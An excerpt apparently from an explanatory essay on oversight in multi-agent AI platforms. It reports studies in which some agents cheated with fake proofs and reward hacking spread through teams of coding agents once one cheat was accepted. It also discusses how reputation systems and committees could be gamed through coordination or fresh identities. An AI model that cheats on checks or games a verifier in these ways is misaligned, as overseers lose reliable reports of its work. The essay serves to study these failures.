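About 24% of the agents raised the alarm without being told to, 14% cheated, and the remaining 62% never noticed the problem. Those that raised the alarm warned others, filed bug reports and proposed better checks. But they couldn't remove a fake proof, reopen a problem or penalise anyone, and nobody was watching the feedback channel in real time.

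Warnings alone also had limited success in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. A single accepted cheat spread through teams of coding agents that seldom cheated when they worked alone. A warning from an honest agent reduced cheating, but most agents still cheated after a warning if the shared record already contained an accepted cheat.

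Members could take over part of the platform's work. A randomly chosen committee, like the one Alechina and colleagues designed, could judge reports in place of the verifier. Each agent could also keep its own reputation scores for other agents. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* suggests that a peer combine the shared score with its own experience, relying more on its experience when it knows the other peer well. A false report would then have little effect on agents that had dealt directly with the accused.

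Private reputations wouldn't keep anyone away from the lake, though, so somebody would still have to control access to it.

A committee would also have to withstand agents that work together or use several names, and the experiments test neither systematically. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their proofs cover a single reporter with a fixed strategy, not coordinated attacks or agents that adapt their behaviour to their current reputations. Their simulations divide agents into good and bad, use no penalty milder than removal, and don't include an adversary that tries to deceive the verifier.

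The populations are also closed. In an open system, an agent with a ruined reputation could return under a new name with a score of 2/3, which is high enough to have any rival checked immediately. An owner with ten new names could start ten checks, and the verifier could make a mistake in each one.
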